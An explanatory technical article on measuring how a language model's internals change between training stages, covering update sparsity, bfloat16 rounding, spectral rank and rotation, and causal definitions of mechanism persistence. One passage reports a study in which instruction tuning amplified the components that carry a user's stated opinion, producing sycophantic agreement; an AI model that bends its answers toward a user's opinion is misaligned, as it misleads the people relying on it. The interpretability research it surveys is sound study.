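# Metrics for how much a neural network's internals change between training stages

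## Training stages, network internals and what it means for a mechanism to persist

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Developers train the model in stages, and at the end of each stage they usually save its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, as a checkpoint. Each stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint, so researchers can compare the two checkpoints to study what the stage changed inside the network, rather than in its answers. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call this model diffing in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

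Many researchers suspect that later training stages mostly redirect abilities the network already has, but this is disputed. There is some evidence that fine-tuning strengthens existing circuits, though Minder and colleagues judged that conclusive evidence was still missing. Settling the dispute requires measuring internal change. The many methods for doing so range from counting altered weights to moving parts of one checkpoint into another, and they do not all measure the same thing.

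### The stages and their checkpoints

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computation. The network is trained on trillions of tokens of text, and after every batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. Many developers then add midtraining on a smaller and more selective mix of data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition and defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one that mixes code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text into general data. The checkpoint before any post-training is the base model.

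Post-training is all the training after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example outputs, such as good replies to a user. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one, often through direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when a program can check the answer, such as the result of a mathematics problem.

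Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates the relative size of the training stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining, and another 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size, to extend the model to long documents. For the larger model, with 32 billion weights, those three stages took about 47 days and post-training about 9, including repeated trial runs. The base model is then trained into three versions. Think and Instruct both go through SFT, DPO and RLVR, but Think writes long reasoning before each answer and Instruct does not. RL-Zero goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

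The team released the checkpoints from every stage, which is uncommon. For example, Qwen 3 32B, a comparable model with public weights, has no public base model to compare it with. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another complete release, from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and written reasoning in Olmo 3's midtraining data to prepare the model for post-training. A trait that looks like a product of SFT may therefore have started earlier.

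### Parts of a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers, and the usual way of describing their internals goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). For each token, the network keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which starts as a vector representing the token. Each layer reads the stream through a linear projection and adds the result of its computation back to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

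A layer has two kinds of component, attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. Some of a head's matrices determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and others determine what it copies from them. The heads of a layer work in parallel, and each adds its result to the stream. The MLP works on one position at a time. It maps the vector to a larger set of units called neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back to the stream's dimensions.

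Once training has stopped, a network's weights are the same for every input, while its activations (the values in the residual stream, heads and neurons) differ from one input to the next. Researchers can therefore compare two checkpoints' weights without running either model, but any comparison of activations depends on the texts they feed in.

These parts make up two larger units. A feature is, roughly, something the network represents. Researchers have used the word for a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an entry in a learned dictionary and a node in a circuit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes this inconsistency to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Here a feature is a direction, and it is more strongly present the further the activation vector extends along that direction. Researchers came to favour directions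 because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and because networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons. This second idea is a hypothesis usually called superposition (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, 2026).

A circuit is the subset of components and connections that carries out one task. In the well-studied induction circuit, one attention head records, at each position, which token came just before. When a token appears a second time, a later head uses that record to find what followed it the first time and makes the same continuation more probable. Listing the features present at either position would not reveal this interaction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes feature analysis, which describes activation vectors in isolation, from circuits, which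 describe how components causally interact.

### Which differences to ignore

Networks with very different weights can compute the same function, so the designer of a metric has to choose which differences it should ignore. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model behaves exactly as before if someone rotates the residual stream and rotates every matrix that touches it to match. Reordering the neurons of an MLP also has no effect. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through, and doubling such a neuron's incoming weights while halving its outgoing ones changes nothing either.

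Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, state the choice formally. The activations of the two networks being compared form matrices R and R′, with one row per input and one column per neuron. A similarity measure m is invariant to a group of transformations if m(φ(R), φ′(R′)) = m(R, R′) for every φ and φ′ in the group, so it cannot detect differences that consist only of those transformations. The usual groups are permutations of the columns, rotations and reflections, uniform scaling, invertible linear maps, shifts by a constant vector, and linear maps combined with shifts.

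Researchers disagree about how large the group of ignored transformations should be. Raghu and colleagues argued for ignoring every invertible linear map, since the next linear layer could always undo one. Kornblith and colleagues objected that this makes all full-rank representations equivalent when a layer has more neurons than there are test inputs, and that training is itself sensitive to such maps. Their score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), is unchanged by rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and shifts by a constant vector, but not by invertible linear maps in general.

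Successive checkpoints are a special case because each inherits its coordinates from the one before. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, observes that there is no reason for the first head of layer 3 to do the same job in two independently trained models. Inherited coordinates are a very good reason for it to do the same job in a base model and its post-trained version. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, joins the lower layers of one checkpoint directly to the upper layers of another, without translation, and the hybrids work well enough to study. A metric for training stages therefore does not need to ignore rotation as a metric for unrelated models does, although ignoring it may still be wise if the question is what the network computes.

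Changes in scale also have to be interpreted carefully. Enlarging the whole residual stream uniformly makes little difference to a layer that normalises its input, but enlarging one direction relative to the rest can change the network's output if a later component uses that direction.

### Four claims about two checkpoints

People who say that training "left the model's internals alone" may mean any of these:

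- The weights barely moved.
- The activations look alike.
- The same information is decodable from both checkpoints.
- The same computation produces the output.

If the weights were identical, the other three would follow. They might not follow if the weights had barely moved, because a small change to a matrix that controls what reaches the output can matter more than a large change elsewhere.

Similar activations do not guarantee a similar computation, nor does a similar computation guarantee similar activations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves this for two-layer linear networks, which compute a hidden state h = W₁x and an output y = W₂h. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, preserves the output but can make the hidden state very different. Changing only W₂ changes the output without affecting the hidden state.

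Braun and colleagues also took a small nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits and rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 training images so that together they formed a picture of two elephants. The network's predicted label stayed the same for every image in the training set. This shows that such a change is possible, but not that training usually produces one. They also find that linear networks must have representations that reflect the task if they are to be robust to noise in their weights, so activations may be more informative in practice than the theorem alone suggests.

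Decodability also fails when a network contains information that its answers do not use. Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and trained probes (simple classifiers) on the models' activations to make the same judgment. He measured both with d′, which is zero at chance and negative when a judge ranks the texts the wrong way round. The probes reached a median of 1.35 on short chat messages and 3.70 on textbook summaries. Many of the models' own answers scored near zero, and some scored well below it. A probe on the average of the raw token vectors, before any layer had run, reached 1.48 on the chat messages, so most of what the probes detected there was already in the wording.

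His second task, which bears directly on persistence, had the models judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, before and after post-training. Several base models still answered poorly, and post-training fixed this, but the probe results alone would not have shown the change.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) urge caution about the last of the four claims. Interventions such as activation patching, which replaces an internal state with one from another run or model, can show that a component affects the output. They do not by themselves show what the component does, because the same effect is often consistent with several explanations. For instance, after someone disables an attention head, later components can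 partly compensate, so the measured effect combines the head's own contribution with that compensation.

### Mechanism persistence

The working definition builds on the last claim. A mechanism persists when the later checkpoint produces a behaviour by the same internal computation as the earlier one. "Same computation" needs spelling out, and Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, supply the means. Let L be a network and H an algorithm. Let τ translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let ω translate interventions on the one into interventions on the other. The network implements the algorithm if

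τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

for every intervention i that the translation covers. In words: tamper with the network, run it and translate the result, and you get what you would have got by tampering with the algorithm in the corresponding place. The match has to hold for these what-if cases as well as for ordinary runs. Two checkpoints then share a mechanism, for a given behaviour and set of inputs, if both implement the same algorithm in this sense.

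Whether two checkpoints perform the same computation depends on which translations between them are allowed. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit that compares two pairs of bits and then compares the two results. A second circuit compares only the first pair, works out the four-bit answer in one step, and copies it to the output. A suitable recoding of the variables turns the second circuit into the first. Without limits on recoding, even circuits this different would count as the same computation, so the definition here allows only relabelling, rotation, rescaling and other invertible linear maps between checkpoints.

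Persistence in this sense comes in degrees, partly because the answer depends on how finely one describes the algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six algorithms sort the list first, and two count. They made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate, so accuracy alone could hardly tell the algorithms apart. Their score asks whether a network's representations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. A high value means that the comparison cannot separate the two. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Two checkpoints that sort in different ways would thus share a mechanism at the coarser level and not at the finer one. (The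 result also tempers the elephants: similarity of activations can track computation when one compares whole families of equivalent networks.)

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges and colleagues (2024) tracked the circuit that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". They found that individual components changed over pretraining while the overall algorithm remained consistent. Trott distinguishes several senses in which two circuits can be the same, including having the same function, the same depth in the network and the same relations to other components, so a mechanism can persist in one sense but not in another.

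Training can also affect one part of a mechanism more than the rest. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version on multiple-choice questions that come with a stated opinion. Post-training left the retrieval of the answer essentially unchanged but amplified the components that carry the opinion. Persistence can also vary by task. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models retrained to fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. These models kept more of the old circuitry on tasks that suit left-to-right processing, and shifted computation to earlier layers on tasks that need the whole text at once.

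### A toy network

In real models nobody knows the right answer in advance, so it helps to have a case where the answer is obvious. One such case is a network with two independent inputs, x1 and x2, each with unit variance. Its hidden state is h = (x1, x2), and its output is the first coordinate of h, so y = h1 = x1. Suppose a training stage then makes one of three changes.

| Version | Hidden state | Readout | Output | Does the computation persist? |
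|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | h = (x1, x2) | y = h1 | x1 | |
| Change A: swap the coordinates and the readout together | h = (x2, x1) | y = h2 | x1 | Yes |
| Change B: read the other coordinate | h = (x1, x2) | y = h2 | x2 | No |
| Change C: enlarge the unread coordinate | h = (x1, 5·x2) | y = h1 | x1 | Yes |

Changes A and C are examples of the substitution that Braun and colleagues describe. In A, Q swaps the coordinates and the readout undoes the swap. In C, Q stretches the second coordinate fivefold, and the readout needs no correction because it gives that coordinate no weight. Change B alters only the readout.

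It matters for change B that x1 and x2 are independent. If they always agreed, the network would give the same outputs before and after the change, even though it would now read a different coordinate. Only an intervention on the hidden state would reveal the difference.

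## Counting how many weights changed

The simplest way to compare two checkpoints is to go through their weights one by one and count how many differ. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, call the share that stayed the same the update sparsity. If a model has n weights, with values θ⁰ before a training stage and θ¹ after it, then

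sparsity(θ⁰, θ¹) = 1 − (number of weights where θ¹ differs from θ⁰) / n.

Sparsity here is the share of weights that did not change between the two checkpoints, so a sparsity of 90% means that one weight in ten changed. Both checkpoints can still be full of non-zero weights.

The count doesn't show how far each weight moved or what the weight does. The toy network has six weights, four that compute the hidden state from the inputs and two that compute the output from the hidden state.

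| Version | Hidden-state weights | Readout weights | Weights changed | Update sparsity | Does the computation persist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | | | |
| Change A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 6 | 0% | Yes |
| Change B | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 2 | 67% | No |
| Change C | 1, 0, 0, 5 | 1, 0 | 1 | 83% | Yes |

Only change B alters the function, and its count is neither the largest nor the smallest, so no cut-off on update sparsity would separate it from the others.

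### Sparse after reinforcement learning, dense after SFT

Mukherjee and colleagues counted changes in public checkpoints. In ten models trained with seven algorithms, reinforcement learning had left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged. SFT had left only 6% to 15% unchanged in the three models they checked. They use "reinforcement learning" broadly, and six of the ten models had in fact gone through preference training with DPO or a similar method. One of the other four was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from the base model to more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning and still kept 86.0% of its weights. (An appendix lists a further preference-trained model at 53.2%, so the true range is wider than the headline one.)

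They then tested whether training only the changed weights would give the same result. After a full training run, they marked every weight that had ended at a new value. They then repeated the run from the same starting checkpoint, with the same data and settings, but set the gradient of every unmarked weight to zero. (A weight's gradient is the rate at which the training objective changes with that weight, and training uses it to adjust the weight.) With DPO, 94.0% of the weights ended at the same value as in the full run, compared with 90.5% for PRIME, an online reinforcement learning method. All the weights agreed to within 0.0001. The retrained models also scored slightly higher than the fully trained ones, with 41.9 against 40.3 on average over five reasoning tests for DPO, and 72.2 against 69.8 on a mathematics benchmark for PRIME.

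This result is striking, but part of the agreement is guaranteed because the frozen weights match by construction. If the DPO run left 81.4% of weights unchanged, as the comparable public checkpoint did, then about two-thirds of the weights that trained ended at the same value. The agreement to within 0.0001 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a typical training step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate. That rate peaked at 0.0000005 in these runs, so a weight would need about 200 steps in one direction to move 0.0001. Many weights in the untrained starting checkpoint would probably pass the same test.

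The experiment also cannot show that training needed these particular weights. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, chose a subset before training instead. They ranked the weights of Qwen3-1.7B-Base by diagonal Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's own output probabilities are to each weight:

Fᵢ = E[(∂ log π(y|x) / ∂θᵢ)²],

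where π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x, and the average runs over prompts and over responses the model itself writes. Training only the top 0.1% of weights recovered 85% of the improvement from full training on a mathematics benchmark, and the top 5% recovered 99%. Random subsets of the same sizes did much worse. Zhang and colleagues note that the subset that supports learning need not be unique. The number of weights that changed is therefore a poor estimate of how many had to.

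### Rounding in bfloat16

Developers usually run and publish language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. It has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next, so the gaps are wider for larger numbers. Between 0.5 and 1 the gap is 1/256, or about 0.0039. If a weight near 0.6 receives an update of 0.0001, the result rounds back to the old value. Near 0.001 the gap is only about 0.0000076, so the same update would change the weight.

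A fixed tolerance can be wider than those narrow gaps. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so a weight smaller than about 0.002 in magnitude can move by one full bfloat16 step and still count as unchanged. When both checkpoints are in bfloat16, a tolerance like this can miss real changes but never counts an unchanged weight as changed, so it overstates sparsity.

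Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, scale the tolerance to the weight. They count a weight w as unchanged if its later value ŵ satisfies

|ŵ − w| ≤ 0.001 · max(|w|, |ŵ|).

Two different bfloat16 numbers always differ by more than 1/256 of the larger one, or about 0.39%, so the test counts only identical values as unchanged. In the checkpoints examined, RLVR left about 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%.

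The effect of the tolerance varies widely between models. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated their count with a tolerance of 0.00000001. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a looser tolerance of 0.00001 to two checkpoints that Zhu and colleagues had also scored.

| Checkpoint | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, stricter test | Counts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B-KTO (preference training) | 96.0% | 71.8% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
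| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 80.8% | 52.5% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| DeepSeekMath-7B-RL | 68.5% | 68.1% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 77.4% | 53.8% | Wu and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues |
| DeepCoder-1.5B | 70.3% | 45.5% | Wu and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues |

The contrast with SFT still holds, since a stricter test can only lower the SFT figures too. But the name of the training stage doesn't reliably predict how many weights change. Wu and colleagues found one SFT model with 60.4% of its weights unchanged and one reinforcement learning model with 46.5%. Mukherjee and colleagues could leave most weights unchanged, or change most of them, with either kind of training. SFT on the model's own correct answers left 91.2% of weights unchanged, while DPO without a preceding SFT stage left under 8%. They concluded that the main factor is how closely the training data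 resemble what the model would already write.

### Why so many weights keep their value

Researchers agree more about these patterns than about their cause. Mukherjee and colleagues originally took them to mean that reinforcement learning trains a small subnetwork and leaves the rest unchanged. In one PRIME run, 72% of the weights never changed, 8% received updates that cancelled out, and 20% ended at a new value. Their explanation was that a model needs little adjustment to learn from text to which it already assigns high probability. They ruled out the penalty that many developers impose for drifting from the starting model as the cause, because sparsity was 69.8% with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

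Zhu and colleagues read this as a claim that most gradients are zero, which would be false. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the bfloat16 values stay the same. They call this update absorption.

Adam, the usual optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), divides each weight's recent average gradient by a measure of the gradient's recent size. Each step therefore moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, whether its gradients are large or small. Miahi and Belilovsky used a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for reinforcement learning. An update to a weight w has to reach about |w|/256 to change the stored value, so a single step is likely to change only weights smaller in magnitude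 than about 0.00077. In the five models they measured, 95% to 98% of the weights were larger than that.

Absorbed updates can still take effect later. Standard training keeps a master copy of the weights in float32, a 32-bit format with much finer spacing, and rounds it to bfloat16 for each run of the network. The updates add up in the master copy until the rounded value changes, which takes about 13 steps in the same direction for a weight of 0.01.

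The clearest evidence comes from *RL's Razor*, in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training in float32 instead of the coarser format. The resulting models performed identically, but the sparsity disappeared. Changing the number format can therefore turn a mostly unchanged network into a completely changed one without affecting performance. Zhu and colleagues got much the same result by raising the learning rate, which made more updates large enough to survive rounding.

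Zhu and colleagues nevertheless deny that precision fully explains the sparsity. They note that their training software already keeps the optimiser's records in float32, and that the changed positions recur across runs. They argue that the pretrained model leads to larger updates in some regions than in others, and that rounding makes this bias look like sparsity. The float32 records are weak evidence against absorption, because the published bfloat16 copy is rounded whatever the optimiser keeps. The recurrence is harder to assess, because rounding alone would produce some of it. Runs from the same base model start with the same small weights, which can cross the rounding threshold most easily.

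The choice of optimiser also affects how many weights change. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with AdamW, a common version of Adam, and with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not rescale gradients weight by weight. The average scores were almost equal, at 55.6 for AdamW and 55.8 for SGD. AdamW left 91.3% of the weights unchanged and SGD left 99.99% unchanged, so AdamW changed several hundred times as many. The paper attributes the unchanged weights to very small updates combined with rounding, and suggests that AdamW enlarges some updates that would otherwise round away.

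Zhang and colleagues offer a reason why gradients might be small in the first place. They prove that a weight's expected gradient gᵢ obeys

|gᵢ| ≤ s · √Fᵢ,

where s depends on the training signal, such as how much the reward varies between responses. For a given s, a weight with little influence on the model's output probabilities must have a small expected gradient. Many weights have little influence on text the model writes itself, because they push the likely next tokens up or down together. After "She drank a cup of", for example, a weight that favours liquids in general raises both "tea" and "coffee" and hardly affects the choice between them. The bound applies to SFT as well, although there s also grows with the mismatch between the example outputs and the model's own. It covers one step at a time, and Adam's rescaling means that a small gradient need not produce a small update. It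 is therefore a better explanation of where learning is concentrated than of how many stored values change.

### How the count changes during training

Because hidden updates accumulate, a longer run usually changes more weights. Sparsity fell throughout the PRIME run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed in 2025, but the decline slowed, and sparsity seemed to be settling near 80%. Wu and colleagues saw sparsity fall gradually in models with 1 billion and 4 billion weights while accuracy went up and down, so a rising count of changed weights did not mean steady improvement. In the 2026 comparison, the trend also depended on the optimiser, with sparsity falling during training with AdamW but hardly moving with SGD. After 500 steps on a set of automatically checked puzzles, AdamW had left 86.7% of weights unchanged and SGD 99.8%.

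These figures compare each checkpoint with the start of the stage. Comparing consecutive steps gives very different results. Miahi and Belilovsky found that more than 98% of weights stayed the same from one step to the next throughout 400 training steps, even though the changes were accumulating. This share can also approach 100% late in a run if the learning rate decays, because each weight then takes more steps to reach the next bfloat16 value. A claim that training changed 1% of the weights therefore means little unless it specifies the interval.

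The count also depends on which copy of the model is compared. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, studied a common setup in which the optimiser updates a float32 master copy while a rounded bfloat16 copy generates the answers used for training. In Qwen3-1.7B, only 0.4% to 0.5% of the rounded weights changed at each step, and the rounded copy lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the master. On 64 logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth, one training step raised the accuracy of a model running in float32 from 0.17 to 0.84, while the bfloat16 copy was still at 0.19 after three steps.

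Almost all of that improvement came from changes too small for bfloat16 to register. Tiny adjustments spread over a whole network can evidently change its behaviour a great deal, so high update sparsity is weak evidence that a mechanism has persisted. Gao and Gao found that after a full run, the saved float32 master could score 12 to 50 points below its rounded copy, although rounding is the only difference between them.

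## Rank, spectrum and location of the weight change

Nearly all of a network's weights sit in matrices, each of which turns an input vector into an output vector. A change to a matrix may affect its response to one input direction or to thousands, and it may strengthen an existing response or create a different one. Counting changed weights does not capture these differences, because it treats the network as one long list of numbers.

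The usual tool for describing such changes is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a weight delta ΔW as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one input direction, vᵢ, and produces output along one direction, uᵢ. The singular value σᵢ is the piece's strength, and by convention the strongest piece comes first. The list of singular values is the matrix's spectrum.

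### Three kinds of rank

The exact rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values that are not zero. Two other measures give less weight to the weak ones:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

If a matrix has n equal singular values and the rest are zero, its exact rank, stable rank and effective rank all equal n. Otherwise they can differ greatly. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 1 and 999 of 0.001 has an exact rank of 1,000. Its squared singular values add up to 1.000999, so its stable rank is about 1.001. Its effective rank is about 63, because that formula doesn't square the singular values, and the 999 small ones add up to almost as much as the large one.

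The right measure depends on the purpose. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) uses effective rank rather than stable rank to predict how far a matrix can be compressed, because stable rank can stay near one even when many directions besides the dominant one are active.

### Nearly full rank, yet concentrated

Mukherjee and colleagues measured the exact rank of the updates in four models after reinforcement learning or preference training. The rank averaged 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum, so they concluded that the changed weights span almost the whole space available to each matrix.

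Almost any noise is enough to give the weight change nearly full rank. Suppose training made a rank-one change large enough to alter many weights, and the developer then rounded the weights to bfloat16. The rounding errors would follow no simple pattern, so the difference between the two stored checkpoints would probably have nearly full rank. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) shows how much the measured rank can depend on the threshold for counting singular values. When every singular value above machine precision was counted, post-training seemed to raise the rank of some OLMo 2 matrices by as much as 1,439. With a threshold of 0.001 or more, the rise was never above 87.

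They also computed the stable rank of two of the updates that Mukherjee and colleagues had measured:

| Update | Exact rank, share of maximum | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B, reinforcement learning | 99.4% | 18.3 |
| Eurus-2-7B, PRIME | 99.5% | 10.8 |

Both columns are averages over many matrices, and they are compatible for the same reason as in the worked example. The strongest piece's share of the squared size is one over the stable rank, which is about 5% in the first model and 9% in the second. That is far more than it would be if the squared size were split equally among several thousand pieces, but the other pieces still hold most of the total. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in other models, where one singular value is clearly larger than the rest but the many smaller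 ones together account for nearly all of the update's squared size.

Update sparsity does not explain this concentration. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *GeoRA* that sparse random noise has a flat spectrum, almost indistinguishable from that of dense noise, while the update from full RLVR training has a heavy-tailed, compressible spectrum. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) reports that preference training also gradually builds up a compact leading part and leaves a substantial tail.

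Concentration doesn't identify the training stage either. In the models Qi and colleagues examined, stable rank ranged from about 11 to 382 for SFT updates and from about 11 to 89 for the reinforcement learning or preference training that followed.

### What the leading direction can do alone

If one direction stands out, it may account for most of the useful change. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) tests this by keeping only the strongest component of each matrix's update, scaling it up to the size of the full update, and adding it to the original weights. Ye and colleagues report that the resulting model reasons about as well as the fully trained one.

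A piece with 9% of the update's squared size has to be enlarged by a factor of 1/√0.09, or about 3.3, to match the size of the full update. Ye and colleagues say that without this rescaling it would be too small to have an effect. The test therefore shows that the leading direction is useful when amplified, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from the rest of the update.

They found that the enlarged piece usually harmed other abilities. In Qwen2.5-7B-R1, keeping only that piece lowered the score on a safety benchmark from 77.4 to 73.2 and on an instruction-following benchmark from 78.2 to 74.6. They infer that the discarded tail preserves these abilities. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the starting model, scored 78.3 and 78.7 without any update, so losing the tail can't fully explain the drop. More likely, the amplified direction does damage that the tail normally offsets.

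Low-rank adapters test the same idea during training. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it, so the update's exact rank cannot exceed a chosen number r. Zhu and colleagues cite a report by Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab that LoRA can match full reinforcement learning even with r = 1. *GeoRA* reports more mixed results. With r = 16 on Qwen3-8B-Base, ordinary LoRA scored 75.6 on the MATH-500 benchmark, while full training scored 78.4. Zhang, Shi and colleagues reached 78.0 at the same rank by starting the adapter from a selected part of the original weights.

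Evidently, a model can learn a task by changing far fewer directions in its weights than full training does. But the adapter and full training may reach different solutions. When Ye and colleagues compared a rank-one adapter with the leading component of a full update, the overall cosine similarity was close to zero.

*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) finds that weights follow a low-rank path during training. For each weight tensor, movement along a single direction accounts for nearly all the task-relevant change, and this movement grows almost linearly with the number of steps. The direction itself can still be a full-rank matrix. The paper's method uses the first 125 steps to predict checkpoints at step 500 or 1,000.

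### Drift and rotation of the original weights

Other measures compare the original matrix W₀ with the later one, W₊ = W₀ + ΔW. Zhu and colleagues define spectral drift, which they call normalised spectral shift, as

NSS = ‖σ(W₊) − σ(W₀)‖ / ‖σ(W₀)‖,

where σ(W) is the list of singular values and ‖·‖ is its length as a vector. If the drift is zero, every strength is the same as before, although the directions may have changed.

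The change in direction can be measured by the principal angles between two subspaces, one spanned by the k strongest output directions before training and the other by the k strongest after. If the columns of U₀ and U₊ are the directions before and after training, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of U₀ᵀU₊. If all the angles are zero, the subspaces coincide. The same calculation works for the input directions.

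Comparing whole subspaces is safer than comparing singular vectors one by one. As *ISO* (2026) points out, the individual vectors are ambiguous when several singular values are nearly equal, because any rotation within that group describes the matrix almost as well. The choice of k matters for a similar reason, since a tiny update can rotate the subspace a long way when σₖ and σₖ₊₁ are nearly equal. Wedin's theorem limits the sine of the largest angle to ‖ΔW‖₂ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁), where ‖ΔW‖₂ is the update's largest singular value and the σ's are the singular values of W₀.

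Zhu and colleagues found small angles and almost unchanged spectra after RLVR, and much larger rotation and drift after SFT. They saw this contrast in a Qwen3-8B model that went through SFT and then reinforcement learning, and in two 14-billion-weight models, one trained by each method from the same base to similar mathematics scores.

Much of this contrast follows from the size of the updates. The squared changes in the singular values cannot add up to more than the squared size of ΔW, so

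NSS ≤ ‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W₀‖_F,

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the twelve cases that Qi and colleagues measured of reinforcement learning or preference training after SFT, this ratio was between 0.0003 and 0.007. Overall drift therefore had to be below 1%, whatever the direction of the update. SFT updates had ratios of 0.006 to 0.29, which left room for much more.

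Researchers also disagree about whether SFT distorts the spectrum. Qi and colleagues examined the same Qwen3-8B pipeline as Zhu and colleagues and judged the spectrum effectively unchanged after SFT, because the cosine between the old and new lists of singular values was 0.99993. But cosine ignores uniform scaling, so doubling every singular value would leave it at exactly 1 while raising the NSS to 1. In the SFT checkpoint, the largest shift in any singular value averaged 8.6% of the matrix's largest singular value. Qi and colleagues note that such large changes are close to uniform, which would explain how both groups could be right.

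*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) finds no strong match between the singular vectors of different base models, and argues that post-training rotates singular vectors much less than pretraining does.

### The three-gate account

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern after RLVR with three "gates". The first limits the size of each step. Reinforcement learning works from the model's own answers, so a step changes the output probabilities only slightly. If this change, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is at most K, and μ is the lowest sensitivity of the outputs along the directions of the update, the step's length is at most about √(2K/μ). The second gate is the geometry of the pretrained model, which steers the step away from the strongest singular directions, where small changes would disturb behaviour most. The third is bfloat16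 rounding, which hides the smallest changes.

The paper proves only part of this account, although its subtitle includes the word "provably". The proofs set an upper limit on how far a step can move the weights, and therefore on how much it can rotate or rescale them. They do not show that the step avoids the strongest directions. The limit is also loose if μ is very small, which is likely in a network where many weights hardly affect the output.

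The case for the second gate is mainly experimental. Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each original matrix from its k largest singular components and labelled the largest entries of the result "principal weights". RLVR changed fewer principal weights and more small weights than chance would predict. Rounding alone could produce both results, since it lets small weights change most easily.

Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model with either half or none of its weights frozen. After 320 steps, its average score on four mathematics benchmarks was 53.8 when only the principal half could change, 55.4 when only the other half could, and 57.4 when all the weights could. The location of the change therefore seems to matter, but not very much.

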